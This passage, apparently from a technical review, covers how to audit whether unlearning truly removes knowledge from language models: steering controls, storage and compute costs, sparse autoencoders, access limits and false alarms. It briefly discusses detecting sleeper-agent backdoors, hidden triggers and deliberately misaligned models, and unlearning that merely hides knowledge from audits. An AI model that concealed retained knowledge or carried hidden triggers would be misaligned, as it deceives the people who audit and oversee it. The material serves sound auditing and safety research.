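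Auditing the removal of one person is harder when several people share the same features. If suppressing a feature makes the original model forget author A, that feature may also support the model's knowledge of author B, who was not meant to be forgotten. If restoring the feature in the unlearned model brings back knowledge of both authors, the two recoveries are not independent findings. The auditor can measure the overlap by suppressing each author's features in turn and testing the model on every other author. Features that cause large losses on other authors when suppressed cannot serve as evidence about one person.

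### When the push supplies the answer

With a strong enough push in the right direction, an auditor can make almost any model give a particular answer. These invented probabilities of "Lisbon" show how controls expose the problem:

| Change to the activations | Unlearned model, novelist born in Lisbon | Unlearned model, author born in Oslo | Retain model, novelist born in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
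| None | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Random push of the same length | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Remove the suppressing direction | 60% | 0% | 3% |
| Add ten times the Lisbon feature | 90% | 86% | 88% |

The last row has the highest recovery but is worthless as evidence, because the model outputs "Lisbon" no matter whom the question is about, and so does a model that never learned the fact. Removing the suppressing direction recovers less, but it restores "Lisbon" only for the right person and only in the model that had learned the fact.

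Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, showed why the Oslo column is needed, using a tiny network that had to report which of 16 features an input contained. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, then tried two repairs, both of which made the B output larger. To see whether the network could recognise B again, they measured how often an input with B scored higher than one without it, where guessing gives 50%. Restoring one constant in the output layer, the bias, raised this rate from 50.5% to 81.5%. Replacing the suppressed score with its absolute value lowered the rate to 15.9%, so the output mostly grew when B was absent.

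The repair succeeded when suppression had changed only the output layer. When training could also alter the earlier layer that represented B, the same repair did no better than guessing in networks where B and another feature pointed in opposite directions.

Random pushes are needed as controls because they can change a model's behaviour themselves. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions were competitive with learned ones on six of eleven tasks once the strength of the push could vary with the context. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that one random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at high strengths, and warns that a single direction is a limited control. An auditor should try many random directions, at the same length and in the same layers as the chosen feature, and include random features from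 the same dictionary. Seo and Kim's random features had a slightly larger effect than their random directions, so comparing against random directions alone could make a chosen feature's effect look more specific than it is.

The auditor still cannot use a random push to tell whether a meaningful push carries information about the answer. As with probes, the auditor has to repeat the test on a retain model and count only how much more the unlearned model recovers. If there is no retain model, the auditor can apply the same kind of push to questions about events after the original model's training data ends. Any improvement on those questions must come from the push or from better guessing.

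## What limits these audits on large models

An auditor can run an 8-billion-parameter model on a few hundred questions in minutes. It is much harder to store activations for large amounts of text, train dictionaries, obtain the right models and work out which of the many differences matter.

### Storing activations

Suppose an auditor wants to save the residual stream of a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, using 2 bytes per number. Each token then needs

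$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes}.$$

Storing activations for ten million tokens takes about 2.6 terabytes for the original model and the same again for the unlearned one. For a model with 120 layers of width 16,384, each set would take 15 times as much space, or about 39 terabytes.

Many measures don't require saved activations. To calculate the mean difference, the auditor can run both models on the same text, add each difference to a running total and discard the activations. At 4 bytes per number, the total takes up about half a megabyte however much text the auditor uses.

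PCA and CKA work this way too. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations of the two models at one layer, the top part of the CKA formula can be rewritten as

$$\text{Tr}(K_X K_Y) = \|X^\top Y\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Each prompt adds its own contribution to that matrix, and the auditor can correct for the averages at the end. CKA needs three such matrices per layer, or about 6.4 gigabytes for all 32 layers.

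Running totals lose the link between a change and the prompt that produced it. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out, so the auditor should also keep a total of their lengths. The auditor must decide in advance which prompts to group together, and cannot later train a probe or check whether one author's facts changed more than another's. A good compromise is to keep totals for general text and save every activation for the forget set. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions, and at 100 tokens per question and answer, the activations would take up only about 10 gigabytes per model.

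### Training sparse autoencoders

SAEs need far more data. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and saved about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations in total. The project used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute, which Google DeepMind (2024) also gives as about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's.

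*Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope, covers the Gemma 3 models. It reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as the first, and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

An auditor who needs only one SAE needs much less compute. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,000 features in 45 milliseconds on eight Google TPUv3 chips. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about a day. Producing the activations takes additional compute, and storing them for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes.

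Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage therefore suits anyone who trains many SAEs on the same layer. An auditor who trains one SAE with settings fixed in advance can generate the activations during training and avoid most of the storage.

The public suites cover these models:

| Suite | Models | Layers covered |
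|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base | All |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 3 of 42 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B, base | 3 of 46 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat | All |

Researchers have also trained SAEs for some Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, but a public SAE may not fit the models in an audit. In TOFU, for example, the original model is fine-tuned on facts about invented authors before any unlearning. For closed models, only the developer can train an SAE. Anthropic trained one for Claude 3 Sonnet and described it in its online research journal, Transformer Circuits Thread.

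To save compute, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made the chat-model SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* by further training the base-model SAEs on conversations in which the chat models had written the answers. The same method can adapt an SAE to an unlearned model. The release also includes versions of some SAEs trained with different random seeds, so an auditor can check whether a finding recurs in a second SAE.

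Gemma Scope 2 also includes crosscoders, but each one combines four layers of a single model, so an auditor would still have to train one that compares the original model with the unlearned one. In a straightforward implementation of a multi-layer crosscoder, compute and parameters both grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to make the growth in compute roughly linear.

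### Methods that need no training

The cheapest remedy is to use tools that don't require a dictionary. Lee and colleagues timed several on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. These are the seconds needed to audit one unlearned model:

| Measure | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 25.8 | 79.9 | 211.7 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | 19.1 | 78.4 | 184.1 |
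| Scoring the model's written answers | 19.7 | 59.1 | 160.0 |
| Logit lens | 6.9 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| CKA | 2.4 | 6.6 | 13.1 |

The Unlearning Depth Score, which measures whether the original model can still use the unlearned model's activations, takes about as long to compute as having the model write answers. It is fast because the auditor calculates the retain model's results once and reuses them for every unlearned model. Scoring all 150 models in the study would take less than an hour at 1B parameters.

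The computing time for this score grows with both the size of the model and its number of layers, because the auditor patches each layer separately. A model with fifty times as many parameters as Llama 8B and four times as many layers might take 200 times as long, or about ten hours of the same card's time. The model would need many cards to hold it, but computing time alone would not rule out the audit.

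Using neurons as detectors also requires no further training. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who already has labelled examples may therefore get better results by training a probe on them.

### Directing an audit to difficult cases

When a test takes too much compute to run on the whole forget set, the auditor has to choose which facts to examine. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find facts that are hard to unlearn. It represents each fact by its circuit, the connections between attention and MLP components that matter most for the model's prediction.

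They first run a simple unlearning method to find some facts that are easy to forget and some that persist, repeating it five times and keeping the facts that recur. Each group provides a reference circuit. If $s_E$ is the similarity of a new fact's circuit to the easy reference and $s_H$ its similarity to the hard one, its difficulty is

$$\frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}.$$

A fact with $s_E = 0.8$ and $s_H = 0.4$ scores $0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25$, so it should be fairly easy to unlearn. The auditor can score it before the real unlearning run, but only after the trial runs that produce the references.

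On TOFU, Cheng and colleagues compared the default forget set with sets chosen for high or low difficulty. Across four unlearning methods, unlearning success averaged 57.8 out of 100 for the default set, 61.1 for the easy set and 43.7 for the hard set. Performance on the retain set was 2.4 points lower with the hard set than with the default one, so unlearning difficult facts is also a good way to look for side effects.

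The circuits for hard facts tended to use later layers. For instance, a connection from the layer 6 MLP to the layer 12 MLP appeared in 30.6% of the hard circuits and 13.3% of the easy ones. An auditor could focus on those later layers, but the hard and easy circuits overlap considerably.

Cheng and colleagues judged success by the unlearned model's answers, so their results don't show that hard facts leave more residual knowledge inside the model. Their difficulty scores also depend somewhat on the unlearning method used in the trials. When they switched that method to UNDIAL, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.76. Another published difficulty measure, based on how much small weight changes affect an answer, correlated weakly and negatively with theirs (−0.27).

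Computing the references took 14.3 minutes for a forget set containing 2% of TOFU, 60.3 minutes for 10% and 103.5 minutes for 20%. Cheng and colleagues report that the time grows linearly with the size of both the forget set and the model. The Unlearning Depth Score took 19 seconds on a model of similar size, compared with about an hour for the references for the 10% set. Even allowing for different hardware, using the difficulty measure to save time on patching makes no sense. It could be worthwhile before relearning experiments or manual inspection.

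An auditor who examines only difficult facts will overestimate how much knowledge survives overall. It would be better to use difficult facts to look for failures and a random sample to estimate how common those failures are.

### Access to models and data

Outside auditors often lack the models and data they need. What they can test depends on their access:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | Main gap |
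|---|---|---|
| Both models, the forget set and a retain model | Run all the comparisons | – |
| Both models and the forget set | Compare activations, neurons and features, or patch between models | Hard to separate residual knowledge from good guesses |
| Both models | Look for side effects and guess the forget topic from general text | Cannot test specific forgotten facts |
| The unlearned model and the forget set | Use the logit lens, probes and relearning | Cannot see what unlearning changed |
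| An interface and the forget set | Vary the questions, and fine-tune if the company allows it | Cannot inspect activations or weights |

The retain model, which is trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten, is the most expensive part of these audits, and nobody has repeated the pretraining of a frontier system just to audit unlearning. Without a retain model, auditors can still compare unlearning methods with each other, but they have no exact standard for judging whether a method succeeded.

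Access to training data can make an audit more sensitive. *Stage-wise diffing*, another method from Transformer Circuits Thread, requires two versions of a model and the datasets used to train them. In initial experiments, it was more sensitive than a crosscoder to features of "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. A developer could run this comparison internally, but an outside auditor would need the developer to share both the weights and the training data.

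An auditor who has only one set of weights can try to build a substitute for the missing model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes fine-tuning a harmless reference model until its activations match those of the suspect model. Prompts on which the two models still differ unusually strongly may be related to a hidden trigger. This could reveal an unlearning method that disrupts activations only on hazardous text. But the technique targets behaviours such as backdoors and censorship, and a mismatch would not show whether the suspect model retains the hazardous knowledge.

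An auditor who can only use a chatbot's interface can't be sure that unlearning caused a refusal, because the refusal may come from a separate filter. Access to token probabilities helps because the auditor can measure how likely the forgotten answer is without waiting for the model to write it. Fine-tuning access is even more useful because it allows a relearning test.

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, the best way to audit it is probably to run the auditor's code on the developer's computers and return only the results. The auditor would not need a copy of the weights, and could keep the test questions secret until the developer had finished unlearning. The auditor would still have to check that the developer serves customers the same model that was audited, for example by comparing token probabilities on a fixed set of prompts.

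### Repeated deletion requests

Most audits compare one original model with one unlearned model. Ren and colleagues describe a more realistic arrangement, in which the developer processes people's deletion requests and then releases an updated model, so each update produces a new model to audit.

Each audit also has to cover the earlier requests, because further training can bring back forgotten knowledge even if it uses unrelated text. After $n$ updates, the total number of checks is

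$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Monthly updates lead to 78 checks a year, and weekly updates lead to 1,378. If each check took the 184 seconds that Lee and colleagues measured for an 8B model, the monthly schedule would take about four hours of computing a year and the weekly schedule about 70 hours.

Other methods don't scale as well. A year of monthly updates would require 12 crosscoders. A strict comparison would also require 12 retain models, because each update adds to the data that the reference model must not have seen. A developer can reduce the work by batching requests, reusing one frozen SAE and checking a random sample of older requests each time. A full audit every few updates would help catch gradual damage that is too small to notice in any single update.

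The developer also has to keep the original model for comparison, which still contains all the information people have asked to have deleted. Saving only the model's test results reduces the problem, but saved activations can also contain private information. For privacy requests, the developer should decide in advance how long to keep this material and who can use it.

### Differences that arise by chance

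Suppose an auditor tests 100,000 SAE features for a change between the two models and flags every feature with a p-value below 0.01. Even if unlearning changed none of the features, the auditor would flag about 1,000 by chance. Testing a dictionary of that size at each of 32 layers would produce about 32,000 false alarms.

If the auditor finds 1,500 features at one layer, up to 1,000 of them may therefore be accidental. If the auditor then retests all 1,500 at the same threshold, on prompts that weren't used to choose them, only about 10 of those 1,000 should pass again. A real change should usually recur if there are enough new prompts.

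These estimates assume that the significance test is accurate, which it won't be if the auditor treats every token as a separate observation. Tokens in the same answer are correlated, as are questions about the same person. TOFU's 400-question forget set covers only 20 authors, so it provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests. The held-out prompts should be about different authors, not just ask other questions about the same ones.

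The auditor can estimate the number of false alarms by shuffling the labels. For each author, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "original" and "unlearned" on all the activations for that author's questions, then repeats the whole search and counts the flagged features. Doing this many times shows how many flagged features to expect if the labels made no difference, and it accounts for features that tend to fire together.

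Even with held-out prompts, the auditor needs a control fine-tune on harmless text, preferably with several random seeds, to identify changes that any fine-tuning would cause. The same precautions apply to choosing a layer, steering strength or dictionary size, because trying many settings and reporting the best one also produces findings by chance.

### Reading the results

Someone then has to interpret the remaining features. At five minutes each, 1,000 features take about 83 hours, and 100,000 would take roughly four working years. Auditors therefore usually interpret only the features that changed most, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025).

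Language models now do much of the labelling. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues gave a language model examples of text that did and did not activate a feature and had it write an explanation. They then gave a model the explanation and a shuffled list of texts, and scored how well it identified the ones that activated the feature. Features that fired less often tended to score better. Tigges and colleagues similarly used AI agents to describe neurons.

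High automated interpretability scores don't guarantee that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores do not separate trained models from random ones. A feature can have an accurate description because it responds to a simple pattern in the text, such as a particular word, that is there whatever the model knows. An auditor can use the description to decide what to test next, but shouldn't treat it as evidence of what the model knows.

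AI agents can also carry out more of the investigation. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an agent was much better at identifying the purpose of a fine-tune when it could read activation differences. Shone and Dunlap ran a blind test on 68 adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. The auditor identified the change in 40% of cases from outputs alone, 61% with activation directions and 75% with neuron readings.

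The 14-point advantage of neuron readings over activation directions is a difference of only nine or ten adapters, so it is less certain than the advantage of either method over outputs alone. The test also used fine-tuned models rather than unlearned ones. An auditor that can identify what an adapter was trained to do might also be able to identify the topic of an unknown forget set, but the test did not measure the separate task of determining whether knowledge of the topic remains in the model.

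*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces lists of features with ordinary text. One copy of a model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without its training data. Anthropic also used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. However, training two copies of a large model takes a lot of compute. In an unlearning audit, a description that mentions the forgotten answer would be a useful lead, but the auditor would have to check that the answer came from the activation and not from what the describing copy already knew.

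Tools for reading activations don't always help agents. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with these tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The transcript may already have contained most of the useful information in that experiment, whereas an unlearned model's outputs may not reveal what the auditor is looking for. Still, the result shows why an automated audit needs a comparison with an agent that sees only the outputs.

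The best test of an AI auditor would use models in which researchers already know what unlearning did. Some models would suppress a set of invented facts they had learned, and others would never have learned those facts. The auditor would have to tell the two groups apart, and its false alarm rate would matter as much as its success rate.

### The gap between tested and deployed models

Most of the evidence about unlearning comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

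| Study | Main method | Size of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hatua and colleagues | SAE features | 117M to 1B |
| Cheng and colleagues | Circuits | 1B for the TOFU tests |
| Lee and colleagues | Activation patching | 1B for the main comparison, up to 8B for checks |
| Kassem and colleagues | Crosscoder for side effects | 3B to 8B |
| Łucki and colleagues | Logit lens and attacks | 7B |
| Deeb and Roger | Relearning | Mainly 8B |
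| Shone and Dunlap | Neurons | 8B |
| Xu and colleagues | Activation shifts | 6B to 14B |
| Chen and colleagues | Detecting traces of unlearning | Up to 34B |

The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as the 8B version. Researchers have applied SAEs and crosscoders to large closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, but to study kinds of training other than unlearning.

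Audit results may change with model size. Chen and colleagues found unlearning easier to detect in larger models, but the Unlearning Depth Score fell slightly as models grew, even when the share of missing knowledge was the same. Lee and colleagues suggest that a small difference in training data shifts a larger model's activations less. Their pass mark of 0.77 comes from 1B models, so it may not suit much larger ones.

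Many large models also use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through only some of the MLP blocks. Unlearning could change the router so that forget-set text no longer reaches the blocks that store the relevant facts. The neurons in those blocks would be inactive on that text but otherwise unchanged, and another change to the router could reactivate them. An audit should therefore compare the routers before and after unlearning and test the unused blocks as well as the active ones.

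A developer could calibrate an audit at full scale without repeating pretraining. The developer would fine-tune one copy of a large model on two groups of invented facts and a second copy on only one group, then make the first copy unlearn the group the second copy never saw. The second copy would serve as a retain model. Facts from late fine-tuning are easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining, so a good result would not prove that an unlearning method removes hazardous knowledge. But if an audit tool could not find suppressed facts even in this test, the developer would have little reason to trust it on the same model's pretraining knowledge.
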